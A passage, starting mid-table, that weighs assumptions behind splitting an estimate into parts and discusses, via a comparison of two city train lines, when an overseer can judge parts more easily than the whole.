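| The list of parts is complete | Unknown | Many helpers can suggest parts, but they may all forget the same one. |
| A reliable formula combines the parts | Partly | Costs always add up to a total, but nobody has the outcomes needed to fit weights for a 50-year plan. |
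| The estimator researches each part | Yes | Helpers have the time, and can record their sources. |
| Holistic estimates are too low and splitting raises them | Unknown | This happened with large almanac quantities, but people may overestimate distant benefits. |

Whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole may depend on what the overseer has to decide. Suppose it is comparing two train lines through the same city. It may judge the parts that differ, such as tunnel length and the number of stations, quite well. The city's population in 2075 is much harder to judge, but it affects both lines similarly. If the overseer instead has to decide whether to build one line, it also needs the population estimate, and splitting the question may not make that estimate any easier.
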